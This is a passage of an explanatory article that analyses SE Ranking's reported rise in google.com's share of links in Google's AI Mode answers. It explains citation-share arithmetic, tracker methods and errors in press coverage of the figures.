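# How often Google's AI Mode cites Google: the March 2026 SE Ranking report

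## What is Google's AI Mode, and what counts as a citation in it?

AI Mode is a part of Google Search that answers a question in a few hundred words, with links in and around the text, and takes follow-up questions in the same session. An ordinary Google search instead returns a ranked list of pages. People who run websites watch AI Mode's links closely because a user who wants to visit a site will usually get there through one. In March 2026, SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, reported that google.com's share of these links had risen from 5.7% in June 2025 to 17.42% in February 2026. To interpret that figure, readers need to know how Google builds an AI Mode answer and what the software counts as a "citation".

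Google announced AI Mode in March 2025, in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, as an experiment in Labs, its testing programme, and invited paying subscribers first. In May 2025 it opened AI Mode to users in the United States without a Labs sign-up (Google, *AI in Search*). Search Engine Journal reported that by the third quarter of that year, Google had extended it worldwide in 40 languages and counted more than 75 million daily users. Google's latest figure is more than 1 billion monthly active users, which its chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave in July 2026 in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google had announced the same milestone in May, in *A new era for AI Search*, and neither statement gave a more exact count.

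### How AI Mode differs from AI Overviews

Many people who have never opened AI Mode have seen an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above ordinary search results. Overviews reach more people than AI Mode, over 2.5 billion a month according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google's systems add an Overview automatically when they calculate that it will improve on the normal results, and often they add none. Users open AI Mode themselves, through a tab or button, and it writes an answer to nearly every query.

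AI Mode and AI Overviews also give different answers. In July 2025, Yudina and Harsel (2025) compared them on 5,000 search terms for Semrush, another seller of search-marketing software, in *How Google’s AI Mode Compares to Traditional Search and Other LLMs*. AI Mode answers averaged around 300 words, and AI Overviews were much shorter. The panel beside an AI Mode answer linked to about seven different sites on average, compared with three for an AI Overview. Google warned site owners in *AI features and your website* that the two features may use different models and techniques and so show different links. A measurement of one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

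Since May 2026, users can type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in an AI Mode conversation, and Pichai now describes the two as one search experience. SE Ranking took both of its measurements before that change.

### How Google produces an answer

AI Mode starts with a step Google calls "query fan-out". A model from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, turns the user's question into a set of narrower, related searches, and Google runs them all at once. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to stop weeds from coming back. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of Search, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches for a single request.

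These searches mostly retrieve web pages from Google's index, which ordinary search also uses. To be eligible, a page must be in the index and able to appear in normal results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. Its owner must also not have opted the site out of Google's AI features. It is less clear how carefully Google ranks the pages at this stage. Rijo describes experiments by the agency DEJAN suggesting that AI Mode relies on FastSearch, a faster, lower-quality retrieval system revealed in American antitrust filings. Google has not confirmed this.

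AI Mode draws on more than web pages. In its launch announcement, Google also listed the Knowledge Graph (its database of facts about people, places and things), information about the real world, and shopping data for billions of products. In its guide for website owners, Google says that answers can include product listings and details of local businesses, and advises companies to keep both up to date through the tools it provides. Google holds this material in its own systems and has its own pages for displaying it.

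A Gemini model then writes an answer from the search results. Engineers call this process "retrieval-augmented generation", or "grounding", and it is meant to base the answer on current pages rather than on what the model learned in training. When the confidence of Google's systems in the result is too low, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead.

Google often changes the model behind AI Mode. According to Rijo, AI Mode ran on Gemini 2.5 from its US rollout in May 2025 and switched to Gemini 3 Flash by default that December, so SE Ranking's two readings were taken on different models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default since 12 November 2026, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*.

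Finally, the answer includes links, which Google describes as leading to pages that support the information in it. According to Google's earlier guide, the models look for more supporting pages while they generate the response, so the links a reader sees may not match the pages that the initial searches retrieved.

### Where the links sit and where they lead

In Yudina and Harsel's test, 92% of AI Mode answers had a side panel of links. About 13% included a "local pack", a block of nearby businesses, and 7% had extra links below the text, mostly where the user seemed to be looking for a particular website. Only 1.7% had no links.

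Google has since changed where links appear. In May 2026, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that answers would include more links, placed right next to the relevant sentence or bullet point. Many answers would also end with suggestions for further reading, and some would include previews of forum and social media posts.

Most of these links lead to outside websites. Those that lead to google.com fall into several kinds:

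- Search-results links, which open another Google search. A reader who clicks the phrase "family hotels in Porto" gets a fresh page of results for those words.
- Business Profiles, the cards on which Google shows a business's opening hours, photos, reviews and location.
- Product Knowledge Panels, the equivalent cards for products, with details, prices and sellers.
- Help pages at support.google.com, where Google explains how to use its own products.
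- Specialised services such as Google Flights. Google counts Flights, Hotels, Maps and Shopping among its "Search services".

YouTube belongs to Google as well, but it has its own domain, so a link to a YouTube video does not count towards google.com.

Suppose a parent in Dublin asks AI Mode whether Porto or Lisbon is the better base for four days in October with two children. The fan-out produces searches on visiting each city with children, October weather in both, family hotels, and direct flights from Dublin. Google retrieves some travel articles, a parents' forum, a weather site, hotel details and current fares. The model writes 300 words recommending Porto, and the finished page has twelve links.

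| Position | What the reader can click | Where it leads | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | The source for October rainfall | A weather site | 1 |
| In the text | A tip about trams and pushchairs | A parent's blog | 1 |
| In the text | The fare from Dublin | Google Flights | 1 |
| Side panel | Travel articles and a forum thread | Six outside sites | 6 |
| Side panel | "Family hotels in Porto" | A new Google search | 1 |
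| Cards | A hotel and an aquarium | Two Business Profiles | 2 |

Four of the twelve links lead to google.com. The Flights link lets the reader check the fare in the answer, and the Business Profiles can confirm an address or opening hours. The search-results link supports no statement in the answer and only lets the reader keep searching. In academic writing, only a link that supports a claim would count as a citation, and Google takes a similar view of some of its own links. The software that produces the published figures doesn't distinguish between links that support a claim and links that don't.

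### What an AI visibility tracker counts

No outsider can see the answers that AI Mode gives to a billion people, so AI visibility trackers work from a sample. The software submits a list of search terms to AI Mode or another AI search tool, saves each answer, extracts the links and counts them by website. For one study, Yudina and Harsel drew 5,000 terms from Semrush's database, balanced them by how often people search for them and by what the searcher seems to want, and entered them into AI Mode, ordinary Google Search, ChatGPT and Perplexity. They collected more than 150,000 citations.

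Semrush, SE Ranking and their competitor Ahrefs all sell software of this kind, mostly to marketing departments and the agencies that work for them. These customers want to know whether AI tools mention their brand, in what tone, and whether a rival does better. Much of the public data on AI Mode's links comes from companies that sell this software, and Semrush's study closes by recommending Semrush's own products. These companies gain when marketers worry about where AI answers link, though that is no reason to discard their data.

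The sample also differs from real use. Trackers often start from the short search terms people type into ordinary Google, but questions to AI Mode are about three times longer, according to remarks by Pichai that Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* in October 2026. AI Mode can also tailor an answer to a user's location and past searches, which an automated query cannot fully reproduce.

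A tracker counts every link it records in the answer as a citation. The Porto example therefore has twelve citations, and the link to a new Google search counts as much as the link to the weather site.

Google uses a different convention in Search Console, its free reporting tool for website owners. It calls a link that opens another Google search a "query refinement" and records no views or clicks for it. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* explains that "the owner of the query refinement link's target page is... Google!" Search Console is meant to show outside site owners their own traffic, and the page that opens from such a link has no outside owner.

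Search Console also groups links that a tracker might count separately. Google gives the example of a card with seven links to five pages of one website. In a report by page, each of the five pages gets one "impression", Google's word for a view of a link, while in a report by site the whole card gets one. A tool that logged every link would record seven. TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted* explains that two results from one site in a single AI feature likewise make one impression in the site's total. Search Engine Journal reports that if a link is hidden in a collapsed section, Search Console counts it only after the user expands the section. A tracker's totals for a site are therefore likely to differ from Google's, even when both are correct.

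### Citation share

SE Ranking's headline numbers are citation shares. The calculation is a single division:

citation share of a website = citations of that website ÷ all citations recorded

In the Porto answer, google.com's citation share is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. For a whole study, the tracker pools the links from every answer before dividing. An answer with thirty links therefore counts three times as much as an answer with ten.

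Citation share is the percentage of all links that lead to a given website. It can differ greatly from the percentage of answers that contain at least one link to that website. Suppose a tracker collects ten answers with ten links each, and ten of those hundred links lead to google.com. Google.com's citation share is 10%, but the percentage of answers that link to it could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten links are in one answer, to 100%, if each answer has one.

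| How the ten google.com links fall | Citation share | Share of answers with a google.com link |
|---|---|---|
| One in each answer | 10% | 100% |
| Two in each of five answers | 10% | 50% |
| All ten in one answer | 10% | 10% |

Citation share is the same in all three rows, even though every answer in the top row links to Google and only one in ten does in the bottom row. The 17.42% figure therefore means that roughly one recorded link in six led to google.com. The proportion of answers containing such a link could be higher or lower.

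A site's share of citations can also change when the number of links to it doesn't. If each answer keeps its one google.com link while the links to other sites fall from nine to four, google.com's share doubles from 10% to 20%. A rising share may reflect more links to Google, fewer links to other sites, or both, and telling which requires the link counts.

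## What did SE Ranking find, and where does the figure of 21% come from?

SE Ranking has published two counts of the links in AI Mode answers. *AI Mode research* (Khromova, 2025) covers answers that the company collected on 20 June 2025. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) covers answers from 12 February 2026. Google.com was the most-cited site both times, with 5.7% of citations in June and 17.42% in February.

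A week after Deda's report, the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported a rise from 7% to 21% instead. Those numbers are not in the text of Deda's report. They may come from counting YouTube as well as google.com, but that would explain the 7% better than the 21%.

### The June 2025 study

SE Ranking submitted 10,000 search terms to AI Mode from the United States, and the published results come from sessions without a Google login. AI Mode answered 9,734 of the terms. The answers contained 122,617 links, an average of 12.6 each, but 39 answers had only one link and one had 58.

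Of those links, 6,971 led to google.com, which gives the 5.7%. Next was the job site Indeed with 1.8%, followed by Wikipedia with 1.6%, Reddit with 1.5%, YouTube with 1.4% and the personal finance site NerdWallet with 1.2%.

Almost all the google.com links (6,824, or 97.9%) opened Business Profiles. Another 137 led to Google's travel services, and a few went elsewhere, including Google Finance. Khromova found none that led directly to a Google search results page, but a button at the bottom of the Business Profile opens a Google search for that business.

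These Business Profile links appeared in only 902 answers, about 9% of the total, and those answers averaged between seven and eight links each. An answer that lists local restaurants or plumbers can easily reach that number if each name opens a card. Khromova also noticed that AI Mode often adapted its answer to the user's location when the search term named no place, which probably led it to list local businesses more often.

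About nine in ten of all links were in the panel to the right of the answer, but 98% of the google.com links were in the text of the answer. Google.com supplied 62.6% of the links in the text and almost none of those in the panel.

Khromova's study reports 310 "AIM SERP links", where AIM stands for AI Mode and SERP for "search engine results page". These were blocks of up to ten web links, laid out inside the answer to look like normal search results. Most of the links led to pages that also ranked in Google's top ten for the same search term. The name is easy to misread, because these blocks are not early examples of the search-results links that became common by February.

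AI Mode can answer the same question differently each time, so SE Ranking ran the whole list three times on the same day. Among the terms that received an answer in every run, an average of only 9.2% of the linked pages appeared all three times, but Google.com's share stayed between 5.5% and 5.7%. Chance variation between runs is therefore far too small to explain a jump to 17.42%, although the repeats can't show what a different list of search terms would have produced.

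### The February 2026 study

The February study was much larger. SE Ranking submitted 68,313 search terms in 20 subject categories and recorded 1,321,398 citations with its own AI Mode Tracker. Google.com received 17.42% of them, or about 230,000. That was more than the next six sites combined: YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, Amazon, Indeed and the property site Zillow. Deda describes the share as "nearly 1 in 5", though one in six is closer.

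| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | 20 June 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| Search terms | 10,000 | 68,313 |
| Country | United States | Not stated |
| Answers received | 9,734 | Not stated |
| Citations | 122,617 | 1,321,398 |
| Citations to google.com | 6,971 | About 230,000 |
| Google.com's citation share | 5.7% | 17.42% |

The destinations had also changed. In February, 59% of the google.com links were search-results links in the right-hand panel, a kind Khromova had not found in June. Business Profiles accounted for 36.1%, a smaller share than in June but of a much larger number of links. The remaining 4.9% went to Google's help pages (1.7%), Google Flights (0.1%) and other Google services (3.1%).

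Deda takes the search-results links as proof that ordinary search rankings still matter, since those results list outside websites. That is reasonable, because a site that ranks well in those results has a chance of being seen. But the reader first has to click the link in AI Mode and then choose the site from the results.

### How the share varied by subject

Google.com was the most-cited site in 19 of the 20 niches, but its share of citations was ten times as large in some as in others.

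| Niche | Google.com's citation share |
|---|---|
| Travel | 53.18% |
| Entertainment and Hobbies | 48.74% |
| Real Estate | 30.54% |
| All 20 niches together | 17.42% |
| Insurance | 6.48% |
| Finance | 5.13% |

In Travel, more than half of the links led to google.com. In Finance, only about one in twenty did, but google.com still came first because the other links were spread over many sites. Career and Jobs was the only niche where google.com did not come first. There, AI Mode linked to Indeed 3.1 times as often as to google.com, and it also linked often to LinkedIn.

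Because the range is wide, the overall figure depends on the mix of niches. Niches with more links have more influence on the headline share, but SE Ranking's description of its method doesn't give the number of search terms in each one. If every niche had supplied the same number of links, Travel, Entertainment and Real Estate would account for 38% of all the links to google.com, and google.com's average share in the other 17 niches would be 12.7%.

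A hotel chain or an insurer would therefore be wrong to use 17.42% as an estimate for its own field. The niche figures are more useful, but they cover only one point in time. Khromova's study has no breakdown by niche, so these reports don't show whether Google.com's share of Travel links tripled or was already high in June.

### Where "7% to 21%" comes from

The figures of 7% and 21% appeared on 13 March 2026 in Search Engine Journal's *AI Mode Data, Ask Maps & Branded Queries Go Live*, a weekly roundup by the news writer Matt Southern. Southern attributed them to SE Ranking and added that one in five AI Mode citations now went to a Google property.

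Southern had already covered the research on 6 March, the day SE Ranking published it. That article, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Cites Itself More Often, With More Organic Links*, reported a rise from 5% to 17%, and put Google and YouTube together at roughly 20%. The later roundup's 21% conflicts with a LinkedIn post it quotes, in which Mordy Oberstein, SE Ranking's head of brand, wrote that "17% of all citations are to Google itself". Southern's July article, Search Engine Journal's *Google Is AI Mode’s No. 2 Cited Domain, Data Shows*, again gave 17% for Google and about 20% with YouTube.

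| Source | Published | June 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 with YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deda | 6 March 2026 | 5.7% | 17.42% | Around 20% |
| Search Engine Journal, news article | 6 March 2026 | 5% | 17% | Roughly 20% |
| Search Engine Journal, weekly roundup | 13 March 2026 | 7% | 21% | Not given separately |
| Search Engine Journal, later article | July 2026 | Not given | 17% | About 20% |

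The roundup doesn't explain the different numbers. One possibility is that they include links to YouTube. Khromova's link counts allow a check for June 2025:

(6,971 google.com links + 1,693 YouTube links) ÷ 122,617 links = 7.1%

This rounds to the roundup's 7%. Southern's wording fits too, since YouTube is a Google property even though it isn't part of google.com.

The 21% is harder to reproduce. Google.com had 17.42% in February, so YouTube would have needed about 3.6% to bring the total to 21%, or at least 3.1% for the total to round to 21%. Deda's text gives only the combined share, "around 20%", which would put YouTube nearer 2.6%, though 21% could also be described as "around 20%". Deda's comparison with the next six sites is also consistent with 21%, because YouTube could have had 3.6% while the six sites together had less than 17.42%. An exact February figure for YouTube would settle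 whether the total was 21%.

Someone who knew that the share had tripled from 7% could also have calculated the 21%, and the 7% might have come from a different company's research. In July 2025, the marketing news site PPC Land reported a study of 10,000 search terms by the search-software company SISTRIX. The study found that google.com accounted for 7.41% of AI Mode citations, not counting YouTube. But Southern attributed both numbers to SE Ranking, and a SISTRIX figure from July 2025 could not explain the 21% for the following February.

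The YouTube explanation is therefore an inference, better supported for the 7% than for the 21%. If it is right, "7% to 21%" describes google.com and YouTube together rather than google.com alone; otherwise, the roundup probably contains a mistake. Either way, the figures to use for google.com are 5.7% and 17.42%. With YouTube included, they are 7.1% and around 20%, about a 2.8-fold increase.

Comparing a figure that includes YouTube with one that excludes it would distort the result. Going from 5.7% to 21% would look like 3.7-fold growth, while going from 7.1% to 17.42% would look like only 2.5-fold growth.

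### Other errors in the coverage

Both of Southern's March articles say that the share tripled in nine months, but SE Ranking collected its two sets of answers 237 days apart, a little under eight months. Counting from June to the month of publication gives nine, but the February answers were three weeks old by then. The earlier answers are from 20 June 2025, although Southern's article of 6 March refers to a report from July and Khromova's page, which contains those answers, is dated 29 August.

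Search Engine Land's *Google’s AI Mode is citing Google more than any other site* made a more serious error about what the percentages measure. It correctly described 17.42% as a share of citations, but then said that Google had cited itself in 5.7% of AI Mode answers in June 2025. The 5.7% is also a share of citations. (Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, one of SE Ranking's competitors.) The percentage of answers with a link to google.com was higher, between 9% and 11% based on Khromova's counts. Business Profile links appeared in 902 answers, and the other 147 google.com links could have appeared in at most 147 more.

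SE Ranking's own report contains the same slip. Deda quotes Yagmur Simsek, a co-founder of Global Cyber Security Network, as saying that Google cites itself in "nearly 18% of AI Mode responses". The report gives no percentage of answers for February, and one can't be calculated from the share of citations.

Southern's article of 6 March also compares AI Mode's 17% with an earlier SE Ranking finding that 43% of AI Overviews linked to Google, and concludes that AI Mode's rate is lower. But the 43% is a percentage of answers and the 17% is a percentage of links, so we can't tell from them which feature links to Google more.

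The phrase "more organic links" in that article's headline may also mislead readers. It refers to search-results links, which lead to Google. In search marketing, an organic result is an unpaid listing that leads to a website, so the headline could suggest that AI Mode had begun sending more people to outside sites.

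## What drove the rise, and how reliable is the comparison?

Most of the rise came from links to search results, which went from none in June 2025 to about a tenth of all citations in February 2026. Links to outside websites also increased, but much more slowly than links to google.com.

SE Ranking used two different lists of search terms and tested each on a single day, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. These weaknesses in the comparison are much less likely to explain the appearance of a new kind of link.

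### One new kind of link

SE Ranking doesn't divide the rise by type of link, but its published figures are enough to do so. The calculation below is not SE Ranking's own. It takes each type's portion of the google.com links in Deda's report and multiplies it by google.com's share of all citations. For search-results links in February, that gives:

59% × 17.42% = 10.3% of all citations

The same calculation for Business Profiles gives 36.1% × 17.42%, or 6.3%. Khromova published the counts for June 2025, so the Business Profile share for that month is 6,824 ÷ 122,617, or 5.6%.

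| Where the link leads | Share of all citations, June 2025 | Share of all citations, February 2026 | Change in percentage points | Portion of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search results | 0% | 10.28% | +10.28 | 88% |
| Business Profiles | 5.57% | 6.29% | +0.72 | 6% |
| Other google.com pages | 0.12% | 0.85% | +0.73 | 6% |
| All of google.com | 5.69% | 17.42% | +11.73 | 100% |

(The second decimal is there only so that the columns add up. Deda's 59% is a rounded figure, so the true share of search-results links could be a tenth of a point higher or lower.)

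Leaving the new links out of the February data altogether gives a similar result. Google.com would then have had about 94,000 of 1,186,000 citations, or 8.0%. If a link to a fresh search doesn't count as a citation, Google.com's share therefore grew from 5.7% to 8.0%, which is a 1.4-fold increase instead of a threefold one.

AI Overviews had links of this kind first. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025), Google made them an official feature there in April 2025, after about a month of tests. Two months later, Khromova found none in AI Mode. She suggested that AI Mode might one day become Google's default search, which would make it pointless to send people back to the old results page. In March 2026, Deda wrote that AI Mode had started to link to google.com "in much the same way as AI Overviews". Deda dates the change only to "not long ago", so it could have happened at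 any time in the eight months between the two studies.

### More links to Google, and more to other sites

Google's share of links tripled, but the average number of links to other sites per answer did not fall. The February average depends on an assumption, because Deda doesn't say how many of the 68,313 search terms received an answer. The February column below assumes that all of them did.

| Average links per answer | June 2025 | February 2026 | Growth |
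|---|---|---|---|
| To google.com | 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.7-fold |
| To all other sites | 11.9 | 16.0 | 1.3-fold |
| All links | 12.6 | 19.3 | 1.5-fold |

SE Ranking reported that Google.com's share of links tripled. This is because links to Google.com grew 4.7-fold while the total grew 1.5-fold, and 4.7 ÷ 1.5 is about 3.1. The average answer gained nearly seven links, about four of which led to other sites.

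Those extra outside links kept google.com's share from rising further. It would have been 22% in February if answers had still contained 11.9 links to other sites. If google.com had stayed at 0.7 links per answer while the number of links to other sites grew, its share would have fallen to 4.3%.

Business Profiles look more important in this count than in the breakdown by share. They rose from 0.7 to 1.2 links per answer, or more than 70%, but the total number of links grew by half, so their share barely moved. Search-results links account for 75% of the extra google.com links in an average answer, and Business Profiles for 19%. The 88% in the earlier table is the contribution of search-results links to the rise in google.com's share.

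The assumption that every February term got an answer is cautious. If some got none, the same links were spread over fewer answers, and the true averages are higher. In June, about 97% of terms got an answer, and at that rate the February averages would be 3.5 links per answer to google.com and 16.4 to other sites. For links to other sites to have stayed at 11.9 per answer, SE Ranking would have needed about 92,000 answers from its 68,313 terms. It could only have got that many by running many of the terms more than once, and Deda mentions no repeats.

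Google's own announcements also suggest an increase in links. *Google enhances AI Mode with embedded links to boost web exploration* (PPC Land, 2025) reports that on 25 August 2025 Google said it was changing how AI Mode presents links, after experiments with where to put them. In December, Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) announced that AI Mode would have more links within the text. In June, the text of an average answer had only 0.4 links to sites other than google.com, so there was plenty of room for more. The December announcement doesn't mention links to Google searches, so it helps explain the growth in outside links but not the new links to google.com.

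SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* also provides some independent support for a general increase. From December 2025 to April 2026, the average American AI Mode answer in its data cited 16.1 different domains. Each domain needs at least one link, so these answers averaged at least 16.1 links, more than SE Ranking's June average of 12.6. SISTRIX used its own search terms, so this can't confirm the figure of 19.3.

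### The effect of different search terms

Google.com's share varies so much by subject that two different lists of search terms can give very different totals. Suppose a tracker collects links only from Travel and Finance answers, and google.com has its February share in each. If 10% of the links come from Travel answers and 90% from Finance answers, google.com's overall share is:

(0.10 × 53.18%) + (0.90 × 5.13%) = 9.9%

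If half of the links come from each niche, the share is:

(0.50 × 53.18%) + (0.50 × 5.13%) = 29.2%

Google.com's share almost tripled from the first list of search terms to the second, even though AI Mode behaved the same way both times. A company that ran the first list in June and the second in February could report a large rise when only its search terms had changed.

The effect on SE Ranking's own figures is hard to judge without a breakdown of the June list by subject. The most-cited sites in June included Indeed and NerdWallet, which suggests that a good number of the terms were about jobs and money. Google.com did relatively badly in both subjects in February. If the June list did lean towards those subjects, it would have understated google.com's share compared with a list like February's, and the true rise would be smaller than threefold.

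Several of the other leading sites also changed between the two studies. Different search terms could explain that, but so could a change in how AI Mode selects sites.

A different mix of subjects doesn't explain the search-results links as easily. If a kind of link appears in no answers, its share is zero however the subjects are weighted. The mix could be responsible only if AI Mode already showed these links in June, but solely in subjects that SE Ranking's 10,000 terms missed.

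That is unlikely. The June answers covered at least local businesses, jobs, personal finance, travel and news. Even in Finance, where google.com's share was low, the new links should have been easy to find if they had been as common as they later were. If 59% of google.com's Finance links in February opened a search, as they did in the data as a whole, a sample of Finance answers as large as June's would contain about 3,700 such links. Deda doesn't divide the types of link by niche, so the true number could be well above or below 3,700, but Khromova reported none.

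The mix of search terms still affects how large the new category looks. With fewer travel terms in the February list, search-results links would probably have made up less than 10.3% of citations, and google.com's total would have been below 17.42%. SE Ranking could run its original 10,000 terms again to measure how much google.com's share has changed on the same questions.

### Could the tracking software have changed?

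A new kind of link can also appear in the data because the tracking software has begun to record it. Ahrefs, for example, improved its parser, which picks links out of a saved page, between two studies of AI Overviews and detected more citations in the second. That study, *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* (Linehan, 2026), reported that 38% of cited pages also ranked in Google's top ten, compared with about 76% in July 2025. Linehan suspects that Google's fan-out searches caused the fall. That may be right, but the links that the old parser missed may also have been less likely to rank in the top ten, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

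SE Ranking doesn't say whether its own software changed between June and February. Its customer help page, *How to use AI Results Tracker Sources*, defines a source as a page or domain that an AI platform "cited or relied on" in producing an answer. A link to a new Google search doesn't obviously meet that definition, and the page has no rule for such links.

The new links appear in a side panel, and Search Engine Land describes some of them as a small panel of search results beside the answer. Such a panel can list several outside websites. Deda doesn't explain how the tracker counts these, for example when an answer has ten ordinary links to outside sites and one search panel that lists three more.

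| How the software counts the panel | Links to google.com | All links | Google.com's citation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link to google.com | 1 | 11 | 9.1% |
| One link to google.com and three to outside sites | 1 | 14 | 7.1% |
| Three links to outside sites | 0 | 13 | 0% |

All three methods are defensible, but switching from the last to the first would add search-results links to the data even if nothing on the screen changed.

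There are good reasons to doubt that this happened. Khromova explicitly reported that AI Mode had no search-results links and contrasted it with AI Overviews, which often sent users to another search. SE Ranking had already studied those links in AI Overviews, so its researchers knew what they looked like.

Relabelling is an even weaker explanation. SE Ranking might conceivably have counted some links as Business Profiles in June and as search results in February, since each profile has a button that opens a Google search. But both types lead to google.com, so relabelling them would change the breakdown without affecting the 17.42%. June also had too few google.com links, 0.7 per answer in total, to account for the 2.0 search-results links per answer in February.

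The published evidence makes a real change in AI Mode more likely than a change in recording. SE Ranking could rule out the latter by describing how its software handled the panel on each date.

### Individual citations change daily, but the total is steadier

Google.com's share barely changed between runs when Khromova tested AI Mode three times on one day, which suggests that its share can be compared over eight months even though AI Mode rarely gives the same set of links twice. Any two runs had only about 19% of their pages and 27% of their websites in common. For 21% of the search terms, no page appeared in all three runs, and only six of the 9,451 terms produced exactly the same pages each time.

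Those results are compatible. AI Mode can replace most of the pages it cites in an answer about plumbers and still attach a Business Profile to each plumber it names, so Google's share of citations can stay about the same. Across thousands of answers, the gains and losses of individual sites mostly cancel out.

Studies over longer periods have found the same turnover in individual links. *How Stable Are AI Citations?*, an Ahrefs study by Makosiewicz and Guan (2026), tracked about 37,500 citations across five AI tools every day for 20 days. Between 50% and 83% of citations were gone the next day, but about three quarters of those came back within the 20 days. Citations that had lasted at least eight days before dropping out returned 96% to 99% of the time, while 34% to 41% of those that had lasted a single day never returned. Makosiewicz and Guan advise site owners to judge their visibility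 by how many of the past seven days they were cited rather than by a single check.

SISTRIX separately tracked AI Mode each week for 17 weeks. On average, 56% of the domains in an answer were new each week. About 86% of the queries had a core of one to five domains that stayed for weeks or months, and 89% of the remaining domains changed from one week to the next. YouTube was often in the core, but Google.com sometimes wasn't. In answers to a German query about IKEA's Billy bookcase, Google.com appeared in some weeks and not in others.

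Profound, another seller of tracking software, reports a more dramatic figure in *The half-life of an AI citation is 11 days*. It followed 883,000 pages across seven AI search engines and found that the median page lost half its citation share within 11 days of its peak. Part of that decline comes from measuring from the peak, because a page's share can't rise above it. The figure also pools seven engines, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI Mode.

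*AI Visibility Rankings Aren't Stable* (Southern, 2026) reports on research showing that AI visibility rankings shift between runs and that a single reading is mostly noise. This matters most to a company that checks whether AI Mode links to its own site. A total drawn from 1.3 million links is much less affected.

The choice of search terms adds some chance variation. Google.com's links in June were concentrated in about a tenth of the answers, so the 5.7% is less precise than it would be if the 122,617 links had been sampled independently. If the terms were drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be roughly 0.2 percentage points. Chance can't explain an 11.7-point rise, but a systematic difference between the two lists could explain part of it.

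### What two single days can't show

Khromova's three runs were all on 20 June 2025, so they don't show how google.com's share varies from day to day or week to week. Google experiments with the position and design of links, and a tracker that catches one of these tests may record something that most users never see or that disappears a week later. SISTRIX's weekly readings cover the period around 12 February 2026 and show no clear trend in how fast domains changed, which is some reassurance that AI Mode was not unusually unstable then. But SISTRIX was measuring turnover, which can stay the same while google.com's share rises or falls.

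Two readings also can't show how the share changed between them. It may have climbed a little each month, jumped on the day Google introduced search-results links, or even been higher in December than in February. Google switched AI Mode to a new model between the two dates, but these data can't separate the model's effect from that of the new panel or the extra links in the text.

The February figure is ten months old, and Google has changed the links again since. If the additions Budaraju announced in May 2026 put four more outside links in the average February answer and the number of links to Google stayed the same, google.com's share would drop from 17.4% to 14.4%. If Google also added more links to its own search results, the share could have risen instead.

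Deda also doesn't name a country for the February searches. SISTRIX found that American answers cited 16.1 domains on average and Spanish ones 11.8, so a change of country could alter the total number of links used to calculate google.com's share. But it probably doesn't explain the increase in links per answer. The United States had the highest average of the six countries SISTRIX studied, so adding other countries to the February sample would probably have lowered the count.

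Khromova also ran the June searches from logged-in accounts and reports that the results were similar to the published, logged-out ones, but doesn't give the logged-in figures. Deda doesn't say whether the February searches were logged in. This could matter for google.com in particular, since answers tailored to a user may name more local businesses and so link to more Business Profiles.

SE Ranking has not released the search terms or the links it recorded. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, as in the tables above, but they can't match the two lists by subject, look for duplicate links or see how the software classified a particular address. A table of the February links by niche and type would be the most useful addition. It would show whether search-results links were common in every niche or mostly in travel and entertainment, and how much the headline figure depends on those two.

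Deda's report recommends SE Ranking's own AI Mode Tracker, a commercial interest that Search Engine Journal pointed out in its coverage. The product's sales page, *Google AI Mode Tracker*, says the company built the tool to cope with AI Mode's volatility and promises "highly dependable, actionable insights". That promise would be more convincing with an error rate, such as the proportion of links the tool misses or miscategorizes.

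That interest gives more reason to distrust the report's framing than its counts. The title of Deda's report is a question about whether Google is "stealing your clicks", but the study counted links and has no data on clicks. The report also gives the types of link, the low shares in Finance and Insurance, and the number of search terms. Readers can work out from these details that links to other sites had increased too, which Deda doesn't mention.

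## Do other measurements show the same thing?

Google.com has also become one of the most-cited sites in AI Mode in other trackers' data, and it is first in the latest ranking. Estimates of how large its share is and when it rose vary, though. In the weeks when SE Ranking measured 17.42%, another company measured 2.85%. Much of that gap may come from how the software counts several links to one site in the same answer.

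### A figure six times lower from the same weeks

Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* covers American AI Mode answers from January and February 2026, a period that includes the day of SE Ranking's count. Similarweb sells web-traffic data and, like SE Ranking, an AI visibility tracker. Of the about 590,000 AI Mode citations it recorded, 16,878 went to google.com, which ranked fifth behind Fandom (which hosts fan-written encyclopedias), Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit.

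Both companies divide by all the citations they recorded, so the two percentages look comparable. Different search terms could explain part of the gap, but they may also have narrowed it. Fandom's lead suggests that Similarweb asked many questions about games, films and television. Entertainment was one of google.com's strongest niches in SE Ranking's data, so those questions should have raised google.com's share in Similarweb's data if both companies had counted links the same way.

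They may not have. Similarweb records a citation "each time AI Mode references a domain in a response". That could mean every link, or one citation per site per answer. The choice matters a great deal for google.com, because its links come in clusters. In Khromova's June 2025 data, 6,971 google.com links appeared in only about 1,000 answers. If SE Ranking had counted google.com once per answer, its share would have been:

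1,000 ÷ 117,000 = 0.9%

The share would have been 0.9% instead of 5.7%, from exactly the same answers. (Removing repeated links to other sites as well would bring it to around 1%.)

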